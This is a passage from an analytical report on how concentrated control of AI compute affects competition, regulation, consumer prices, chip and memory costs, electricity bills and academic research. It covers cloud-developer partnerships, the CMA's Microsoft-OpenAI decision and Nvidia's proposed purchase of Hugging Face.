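**Confidential information.** Any company that rents out compute can see how much a customer uses and how fast its needs are growing. Cloud companies that invested in AI developers saw far more. One received weekly revenue trends and updates on its partner's customers, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning infrastructure. At least one had access to the answers its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on them. The three cloud companies also run marketplaces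 where customers choose among many developers' models, including the cloud company's own. At least one tracked how often customers chose its models over others' and used the numbers in business decisions, which also affects developers that never signed a partnership.

A cloud company that also sells office software can bundle its AI model with that software. Customers have then already paid for an AI assistant, and a developer with a better one has to persuade them to pay for a second. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries about a dominant cloud company favouring its own AI through prices, access to compute, bundling and technical integration.

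FTC staff accused nobody in the study of breaking the law and wrote that the effect on competition was beyond its scope. The commissioners disagreed about how much could be concluded from it. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, said in an FTC press release that such deals "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but called the part about possible effects speculation and advised readers to skip it. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

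Ferguson is right that a year-long study of three partnerships cannot show what happened to the whole market. But the exclusivity and parity clauses in the signed contracts show that investors had the means to favour themselves. The published study does not show any investor deliberately depriving a rival of chips.

### What the authorities decided

Authorities elsewhere mostly asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers, so they did not go on to assess harm. The fullest account is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

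British law distinguishes three levels of control over a company: the ability to influence its policy materially, the ability to determine its policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when the buyer moves up a level. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI since its first $1 billion investment in 2019. But the CMA had seen no reason to investigate that year, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and the deadline for reviewing that step had long passed.

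In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any of his staff who wanted them, and the board reinstated him within days. The CMA then opened its inquiry into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI's policy in practice. Its main concern was that Microsoft could restrict access to models rather than chips, by denying OpenAI's models to other cloud companies and to makers of competing office software. It also considered whether other sellers of AI compute would lose an important customer if OpenAI were tied to Microsoft.

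In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. The CMA said its decision did not mean that the partnership raises no competition concerns.

The inquiry took 15 months. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the CMA reviewed large volumes of internal documents while the partnership's terms kept changing. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged" and pointed to the government's call for regulators to help economic growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. In 2024 the European Commission had also concluded that the partnership did not fall under its merger rules. The CMA also closed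 its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

These outcomes are weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. Merger law is designed for takeovers that happen at a particular moment. A cloud company that gains influence through successive investments and supply contracts may never meet the legal test for a merger, or may meet it years before an authority investigates. Authorities can still use the rules against abuse of a dominant position, but they must then prove dominance and specific conduct, which usually takes longer.

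### How the deals have changed

If the partnerships had locked the developers in, OpenAI and Anthropic should still depend on their first investors. Both now use several clouds.

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft chose not to provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. That allowed Stargate, a project with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on American data centres. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

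Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated again in 2026, and OpenAI can now sell its models through other clouds.

Anthropic has spread its business even more widely, across Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. It has also been buying Google's chips, which used to be available only in Google's cloud.

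This is good evidence that the largest developers are not locked in to a single supplier, but weaker evidence about other developers. OpenAI was in a strong position to bargain because it needed more compute than Microsoft could deliver and many companies were eager to supply it. A start-up that needs 2,000 chips does not have that leverage.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to make very large spending commitments to gain the freedom to choose between suppliers. Anthropic can make Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete to provide new capacity, but it can't do the same with the $276 billion it already owes them. If demand for Claude fell, it would still have to pay, and its suppliers would be well placed to ask for shares or exclusive rights in exchange for easier terms.

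### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

Chip designers can also favour or exclude rivals. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that 18 million developers use the site, which holds more than 3 million models. Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so the price is about 86 times revenue.

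The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia could favour itself without removing anything from the site, by making sure that every new model runs well on its own chips from the first day and letting support for AMD's or Google's chips arrive late and full of bugs. Developers who started on Nvidia chips would then tend to stay, because they would have built on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which doesn't work on other companies' chips.

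Nvidia has a clear incentive to exclude rival chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, it would need to sell only 5,000 more to bring in as much revenue as Hugging Face does in a year. Its ability to exclude them is less certain, because anyone may copy most open-weight models to another site, and users who noticed worse support for other chips could leave, though moving 18 million developers would take time.

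Nvidia says it will keep the platform open source and available on many clouds, and presents the deal as support for open models against closed systems such as OpenAI's. The deal could provide that support, because a chip company gains when more people run models and so has more reason than most companies to fund free ones.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face deal is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under the Biden administration. The investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software helps to run large clusters, and its licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Such bundling would work only during a shortage, since a promise of more chips is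 worth little when anyone can buy them.

By late October the department had not made a public "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. France's competition authority said in July that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

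It is unclear whether the European Commission can review the deal. It normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are below that. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They argue that Europe could come to depend on one company's chips instead of a few companies' models.

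An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026 on whether the Commission had the right to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company that makes software for sharing chips efficiently among many users. That deal, too, fell below the thresholds, but Italy used a national power to call in small deals and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case and approved the purchase in December 2024. If Nvidia wins its challenge, national authorities will find it harder to refer purchases of small but important AI companies to the Commission. If it loses, a referral of the Hugging Face deal becomes more plausible.

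### Separation, equal treatment and the case for leaving integration alone

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose stronger remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is structural separation, which would forbid a company that rents out compute from also selling AI models. Another is a non-discrimination rule, which would let the company do both but require it to serve rivals on equal terms.

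Separating cloud companies from AI developers removes the incentive to disadvantage rivals. A cloud company with no model of its own and no stake in a developer gains nothing when a developer that rents from it loses customers, so *d* in the formula above is zero. A non-discrimination rule leaves the incentive in place but forbids the company to act on it. The regulator must then decide whether a six-month wait was necessary, and what counts as equal terms when Google's own laboratory does not pay market rent for its TPUs. A narrower rule could forbid the cloud business to pass customers' information to the company's AI laboratory. This would cost less to comply with, but the company could still charge rivals more or make them wait longer.

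The main argument against separating cloud companies from AI developers is that integration helps finance capacity. Microsoft financed compute for OpenAI years before ChatGPT existed. In the FTC's documents, one cloud company reasoned that building for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. A separated cloud company could not use the capacity internally, so it might build less or demand longer commitments from customers. The CMA accepts that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring models to market sooner.

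Ferguson warned that rushed regulation could strangle AI "in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries, but he also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt the threat they pose. The South China Morning Post's *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI* reports that when the FTC began its study, Microsoft said partnerships between American companies kept the country ahead in AI, while Google said the inquiry might shed light on companies that lock customers in.

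Oracle and CoreWeave weaken the financing argument. Both have built very large amounts of AI capacity without a frontier model of their own, backed by long contracts with developers. Data centres can therefore be financed without integration, though lenders may charge more when a cloud company depends on two or three tenants. Separation would also have a drawback at Google, because DeepMind is one of the few frontier developers that do not have to rent compute from a competitor, and splitting it off would make it another tenant.

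The case for limits on sharing customers' information is fairly strong, because they cost little and do not reduce the amount of compute anyone builds. Full separation is harder to justify while cloud companies keep signing large contracts with their competitors. None of these remedies would produce more chips, so in a shortage equal treatment would change which customers wait but would not shorten the queue.

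### What a financial bust would do

AI developers' freedom to choose among clouds depends on a boom in which many companies are willing to borrow and build. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of American railway mileage went into receivership, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed lines into a few large systems.

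In an AI crash, specialist cloud companies with large debts and few customers would probably fail first, along with developers that could not meet their spending commitments. Companies with profits from advertising, retail or office software could then buy the failed firms' chips and models cheaply and hire their staff.

Merger rules might not stop large owners of compute from buying smaller ones. If Microsoft, with roughly 17% of the world's AI compute, bought CoreWeave, with about 4%, the index of ownership concentration would rise by 2 × 17 × 4 = 136 points but stay below 1,500, which is under the level at which US agencies presume harm. Several such purchases could follow one another. Authorities are also more lenient when the company for sale would otherwise close.

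*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares the boom with the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the cheap assets instead of the technology giants. The hyperscalers may also have less money to spare than Wheeler's argument requires, since they are borrowing to build. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urges governments to prepare now to refuse them a rescue.

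Railway track and fibre last for decades, so people who bought them in a crash still had valuable assets when demand returned. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as faster ones appear. In a similar crash, a buyer would benefit for longer from the buildings, power connections and engineers.

A bust would also leave many chips idle for a while. Excluding a rival would then achieve little, because it could easily rent chips from another provider. Exclusion would become a danger later if a few companies bought up most of the capacity and demand then recovered, making chips scarce again.

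## Effects on prices, choice and access for consumers

Under Sastry and colleagues' third premise, people who use AI may be worse off if the holders of compute face few competitors. A company with few competitors can charge well above its costs, offer less variety, or collect more personal data than users would accept if they had alternatives. It can also let quality decline, which users of AI models may not notice. For example, a developer that sends some requests to a smaller, cheaper model at busy hours effectively raises its price without changing its price list.

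Large AI companies also have advantages for users, because they spread the cost of training over more sales and leave fewer chips idle. Suppose a hundred companies each need 1,000 chips on average to serve their customers, with a standard deviation of 200 chips. A company that keeps two standard deviations in reserve for busy hours needs 1,400 chips, so all hundred need 140,000. If one company served everyone, and the fluctuations in demand were independent, they would largely cancel out. The standard deviation would be 200 × √100 = 2,000 chips, so the company would need only 104,000 chips with the same reserve rule. In practice the saving is smaller, because most people in a country use AI at the same hours. Small developers also get part of this saving when they rent chips from a large cloud company.

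To separate the effects of concentration from those of AI's size, it helps to ask whether each would still occur if a hundred firms shared the world's compute equally. Based on the stock at the end of 2025, each firm would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A training run as large as Grok 4's would use all of a firm's compute for about ten weeks. A hundred-firm market would therefore probably have lower profit margins, but also later and weaker frontier models.

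### The "double harm" model

An AI monopoly could hurt people who never buy AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country whose businesses buy AI from a single foreign company, with the profits leaving the country. Only one sector can use AI. It has many firms selling slightly different products, and new firms can enter freely. Each firm adopts AI completely or not at all, and those that adopt it need no unskilled workers. The displaced workers all move to the other sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall.

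The AI company can charge for each unit of use and can also charge every firm a fixed fee for access. The usage fee makes each product more expensive to produce. The access fee makes it more expensive to be in business at all, so fewer firms survive and customers have less variety. Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one expression for the country's real income with AI, relative to its real income without:

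(*m*₀ ÷ *m*)^*α* × (*F* ÷ (*F* + *φ*))^(*α* ÷ (*σ* − 1)) × (*Y* ÷ *Y*₀)

The first term compares the cost of producing one unit before AI (*m*₀) and after (*m*). *α* is the share of spending on the sector that uses AI. The second term is the loss of variety. *F* is a firm's ordinary fixed cost, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* is higher when customers see the products as closer substitutes. The last term is the change in national income.

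Suppose half of all spending goes to the AI-using sector, there is no access fee, AI halves the unit cost, and national income stays the same. The expression equals 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, so the country is 41% better off. Now suppose the monopolist raises its usage fee until AI costs firms as much as the old method. Suppose also that lower wages make the old method 5% cheaper and, together with the fees paid abroad, reduce national income by 5%. The expression then equals (1 ÷ 0.95)^0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.97, so the country is slightly worse off than if AI had never arrived. Firms still adopt AI because no single firm gains by returning to the old method.

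An access fee equal to a firm's other fixed costs would halve the number of firms at a given level of income. With *σ* = 3, that alone would reduce real income by 16%. A regulator that caps only one of the two fees achieves little, because the monopolist raises the other.

The "double harm" falls on displaced workers, whose real wages can fall when AI first arrives at a low price and again when the supplier raises that price. In this model, firms that use AI employ no unskilled workers whatever the price, so a small increase brings back no jobs and makes goods more expensive. In a standard model, the increase would help these workers because firms would use less AI and hire more people. Only the second harm comes from market power, since AI would still displace workers if many suppliers competed, and perhaps more of them because it would be cheaper.

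The result depends heavily on all-or-nothing adoption. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) study how a socially minded AI company should set its prices, and find that one concerned mainly with stable employment should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. Higher prices protect workers when they slow the spread of AI. If businesses automate one task at a time and compare costs at each step, a higher price probably does save some jobs. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

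Athey and Scott Morton's assumptions best fit a country with no frontier developer. In the United States, most of the profits would stay in the country, though little of that money would reach the displaced workers. The real market also has several suppliers, and open-weight models limit what any of them can charge. Athey and Scott Morton call their economic models deliberately stylised and name open models as a possible check on market power. The harm a supplier can do therefore depends on how far its prices exceed its costs.

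### How fast prices are falling

AI of a given ability has become much cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

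The cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, developers of the best models have market power for only a short time, and the premium is paid by customers who can't wait for prices to fall.

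Many business customers want better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers pay per token has hardly changed. Customers have used the savings to move to better models. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that open-ended work involves retries and a person who checks the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. The 13-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how customers' bills change.

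Competition accounts for only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. To isolate technical progress, the paper looked only at open models, where competition among many hosts leaves little room for profit margins to change, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Better algorithms alone accounted for a roughly threefold fall each year. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so algorithms and chips together would lower prices about fourfold a year (3 × 1.3 ≈ 4). The remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6 comes from everything else, including thinner margins.

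### Why falling prices do not prove competition

A monopolist's prices fall too when its costs fall. If customers respond to price with a constant elasticity *ε*, meaning that a 1% increase in price reduces sales by *ε*%, then the most profitable price is:

price = cost × *ε* ÷ (*ε* − 1)

With a price elasticity of demand of 1.25, a monopolist charges five times its cost. If the cost of producing a million tokens falls from $13 to $1, the monopoly price falls from $65 to $5, while the price in a perfectly competitive market falls from $13 to $1. Both prices fall 13-fold, but the monopolist's customers still pay five times as much as they would in the competitive market.

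Prices can also be too low to last. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the price decline would remain if Epoch AI added AI companies' losses to their prices, since investors have been paying part of users' bills. Customers benefit from this subsidy while it continues, but if it drives out competitors without such patient investors, the survivors may then raise prices.

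Margins are better evidence than price trends, and Anthropic's share filing allows a rough estimate. In the first half of 2026, the company spent less than $3 billion on compute for serving customers and had revenue of $16.3 billion, so this compute cost at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The true margin is narrower because this estimate excludes support staff and payments to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. Even so, Anthropic overall was clearly not selling its answers for less than they cost to produce, although it may have lost money on free users and its heaviest users.

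In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that OpenAI's prices barely covered the cost of serving users. Anthropic's much wider margin two years later suggests that price competition at the frontier has eased, though the two figures cover different companies and use different methods. Anthropic spent most of that margin on research. If a hundred firms competed, they would find such a margin hard to keep, and without it they could not fund research on today's scale. Customers would pay less to use existing models but wait longer for better ones.

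Market shares have become more even over the same years. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the concentration index for the language-model market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. This is roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five, though the market still counts as highly concentrated under the US guidelines.

Du also finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes the change to competition. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a date fit the data better than a single line. The result is good evidence that the trend changed, but the test cannot identify the cause, and more efficient models came out at about the same time.

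### Choice and switching

Competition protects users only if they can recognise a good alternative and move to it. Such alternatives exist. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on a leaderboard based on users' votes. At that gap, users would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. They would prefer the answer from Alibaba's best model to the leader's about 42% of the time.

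Demirer and colleagues have the most detailed data on what customers do. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and checked many of the results against usage data from Microsoft's cloud. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on offer grew from 253 to 651, the number of companies making them from 43 to 85, and the number running them for customers from 27 to 90. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. The ten leading models at the end of the period had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

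Price has surprisingly little influence on which AI models customers choose. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they account for less than 30% of the tokens that customers use. Customers must therefore care about something the test scores don't measure. Closed models may be more reliable on long tasks, or customers may distrust the companies behind some open models. As a result, open models restrain the leading developers' prices less than their low prices would suggest.

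Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one company raises its price for running a model by 10%, its sales fall by only slightly more than 10%. They compared companies that offer the same model, so customers could have bought nearly the same thing elsewhere. If a 10% price rise cut sales by 11%, the most profitable price would be eleven times cost. Companies that host open models charge far less than that, probably because customers who hardly react within days leave over the following months. The estimate uses day-to-day price changes, so it is a better measure of customers' short-term inertia than of companies' long-run market power.

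Most firms also rely mainly on one model. The share using more than one in a month rose from about a quarter to a half between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Firms may also stay with one model because switching requires them to rewrite their instructions and test everything again. Bologa lists high switching costs among the worries of regulators in Europe and the United States.

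Two of the study's four authors work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. The study also has two limitations as evidence about consumers' choices. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most businesses do. The study also leaves out people who use chatbots directly. A person can open a competing chatbot in seconds, but an assistant that has two years of their conversations is harder to replace. Having more firms to choose from would not make that history easier to transfer, unless the law required firms to make it so.

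More competitors might make privacy worse. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that competition can be harmful when companies earn money from surveillance and manipulation. If a hundred companies offered assistants funded by advertising, each would be under pressure to learn more about its users than its rivals did. In that case, a privacy law would help users more than breaking up the largest companies would.

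### Rising rents for chips

While AI answers have become cheaper, the chips that produce them have become more expensive to rent. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that rents had risen by about 30%, and they have risen further since. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, 22% more than a month earlier, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn cited by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Rents for a four-year-old chip like the H100 would normally be falling. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

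These figures are uncertain because the market is opaque. SemiAnalysis builds its price index by polling cloud companies and their customers (*The Great GPU Shortage*). In mid-October, an index of completed deals put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who can negotiate pay less than those who rent at the listed price, most of whom are small.

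Higher chip rents slow the fall in AI prices but have not reversed it. Producing an answer costs roughly the hourly rent of a chip multiplied by the chip time used. If rents rise by 30% in a year and the price of an answer falls 13-fold, the chip time per answer must have fallen about 17-fold, assuming constant margins. If rents had stayed level, the price would also have fallen about 17-fold.

A hundred owners would have charged less for compute only if today's large owners are holding chips back to raise the price. Suppose an owner with 25% of all chips leaves idle chips equal to 1% of the market. It loses the rent on those chips, so it breaks even only if rents on its remaining 24% rise by 1 ÷ 24, or about 4%, ignoring the electricity it saves. An owner with 2% of all chips would need rents to double. Google could therefore conceivably profit from holding back chips in a severe shortage,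 while a small owner could not. But the large cloud companies have been borrowing to build capacity as fast as they can, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep compute scarce. The high rents of 2026 look like the result of demand growing faster than supply. If so, a hundred owners would have charged them too.

Market power is easier to see in chip design than in cloud computing. In its 2025 financial year Nvidia had a gross margin of about 75%, so a chip that cost $25 to produce sold for about $100. Dividing the same chips among a hundred cloud companies would not change that margin. Even if Nvidia charged much less during a shortage, the cost of renting chips would not fall, because customers would still bid against one another for the same number of chips, and the cloud companies would keep the difference. Lower prices from Nvidia would help users only once its manufacturers could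 produce more.

### Rationing and restricted release

Companies that run short of compute may limit use instead of raising prices. When a new image generator became popular in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "our GPUs are melting", and the company temporarily restricted how many images people could make. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. Such limits raise the price for the heaviest users, who have to buy a more expensive plan or stop work when they reach the limit.

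Some ways of rationing compute benefit customers. OpenAI charges half the normal price for requests that can wait up to a day and more than the normal price for requests that get priority. A researcher who needs to classify a million documents by tomorrow saves money, and a company with a customer waiting can pay more for a faster answer. Customers without large contracts do worse when capacity runs out, as start-ups did in 2023.

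If the same number of chips were divided among a hundred sellers, they would still have to turn customers away. They would probably rely more on higher prices and less on waiting lists, since a customer in a queue could try another seller. That would help people who can pay more. A student on a free plan might prefer today's arrangement, in which large companies give away limited access to attract future subscribers.

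Developers also restrict their strongest models for reasons other than capacity. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020 but admitted customers only from a waiting list until November 2021, partly to watch for misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to a limited group of organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Everyone else had to wait for access to the better model.

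Restricted release depends on concentration more than any other effect on users does. If a hundred firms were equally close to the frontier, one of them would probably sell what the others held back, so restraint would achieve little. When only a handful of developers are that close, a few decisions can delay access for everyone. Consumers can't use the model during the delay, but they gain some protection from its misuse. The delay lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

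### Phones, computers and electricity bills

Some of the costs of AI fall on people who don't use it. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the companies that make it also make the memory in phones and laptops, largely in the same factories. Supply agreements and advance orders for AI now take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and personal computers each to fall by about 14%.

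More expensive memory hurts the poorest buyers most. IDC expects the number of phones priced under $200 to fall by two thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. For many people, such a phone is the only way to use the internet, and therefore AI. Memory prices have also made home computers more expensive, which weakens an alternative to the large developers, running open models at home. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are no more than a year behind the frontier.

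The memory shortage comes mainly from the volume of AI computing, since the same chips would need just as much memory if they were spread across a hundred firms. Concentration may make the shortage somewhat worse. In October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed at 900,000 memory wafers a month, a large part of world output. Few small firms could reserve that much supply years ahead. This kind of memory also has only three large makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which profit from high prices while they decide how quickly to build new factories.

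Demand from data centres can also raise electricity costs, though the effects are local. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a later year. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

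Large new customers can also lower other people's bills, because they share the fixed cost of power lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that retail prices tended to rise less in American states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. A data centre that uses spare capacity in existing lines and power plants spreads their cost more widely, while one that requires new lines or plants may add to everybody's bill.

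If a hundred firms shared the world's AI compute, total demand for power would be about the same, but different people might bear the cost. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that utilities compete for large data centres by offering special contracts, often confidential, and can recover the lost revenue from households. A company that plans to spend billions of dollars at one site can demand such terms and threaten to build in another state. A firm with a hundredth of the world's compute, spread over several sites, would more often have to pay the standard rate.

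## Who decides what AI research is done and who can check it

Sastry and colleagues' fourth premise is that the holders of compute decide what AI to build and who may examine it, which affects even people who never buy AI. For research, the premise combines three claims: scarce compute keeps academics out of some topics, steers the field towards commercial questions, and weakens outside scrutiny of companies' models. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a professor who cannot afford to train a large model may still choose her own questions, and a company with an enormous cluster may still let outsiders inspect what it builds.

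### Topics that academics have left to companies

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that academics had withdrawn from research that needs a lot of compute. Among 650 notable models, they classed as large those whose training compute was in the top quarter for their time. Universities' share of large models fell from about 65% to 10% in roughly a decade, and by 2022 companies alone were training 81% of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

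The same study searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields for words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and compared 2012 with 2021. Where such words became 10% more common, the share of papers by academics alone fell by 1.73%. In language modelling it fell by 2.76%. This suggests a link, but 25 subfields is a small sample, and the word list also includes general words such as "engineering", "costs" and "days". The cause could also run the other way. Companies may have moved into machine translation because they could sell it, and brought their large clusters with them.

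In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared industry's share of the inputs to AI research with its share of the results. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. At leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with a university, had the best model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of AI research was pricing academics out.

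These numbers cover the most expensive AI research before ChatGPT. They are good evidence that academics were excluded from building the largest models, but we can't infer much from them about the rest of AI research, because they would look much the same if academics had continued to do a great deal of valuable work on smaller models.

Academics cannot train such models because they have too little hardware of their own. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey in which the typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four Nvidia A100s, among the GPUs respondents named most often, would cost $76,000 at the paper's prices. At 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a month. A training run as large as Grok 4's needs about 390,000 times as many.

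The shortage affects smaller experiments too. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for their 2023 paper *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. In the previous year, 57% of the researchers had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked computing resources.

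A survey of academic and industry researchers found no statistically significant gap in GPUs between the two groups. Fifteen respondents had 86% of all the GPUs reported. Most company researchers were therefore in much the same position as academics, and the main divide was between a few very well-equipped teams and everyone else.

In poorer countries, the shortage of compute can limit teaching. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) reports that students often learned AI only as mathematics because they had no GPUs to train a model on. Faculty and students blamed university administrators and national funding bodies as well as hardware prices, so cheaper chips alone would not have solved the problem.

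### Whether more GPUs lead to better research

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They identified 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They then used a language model to extract the GPUs each paper reported. More GPUs were associated with higher acceptance rates and more citations. Citations were more strongly associated with the GPUs' total speed than with their number.

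This does not show that an extra GPU makes a paper better or more influential. A famous laboratory has more chips, but also more engineers and authors whose work other researchers already follow. A promising project may also attract more compute because it is going well. The evidence on acceptance is especially thin, since only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers. Hao and colleagues examined 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers and found that GPU use was distributed very similarly in the accepted ones.

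The data are also incomplete. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs the work used. Hao and colleagues asked authors directly and compared their answers with their papers where they could. Of the authors in that comparison, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments left out of the paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that more GPUs do not inherently lead to higher impact.

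*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of all reported GPU capability, but only 27 to 32% of citations.

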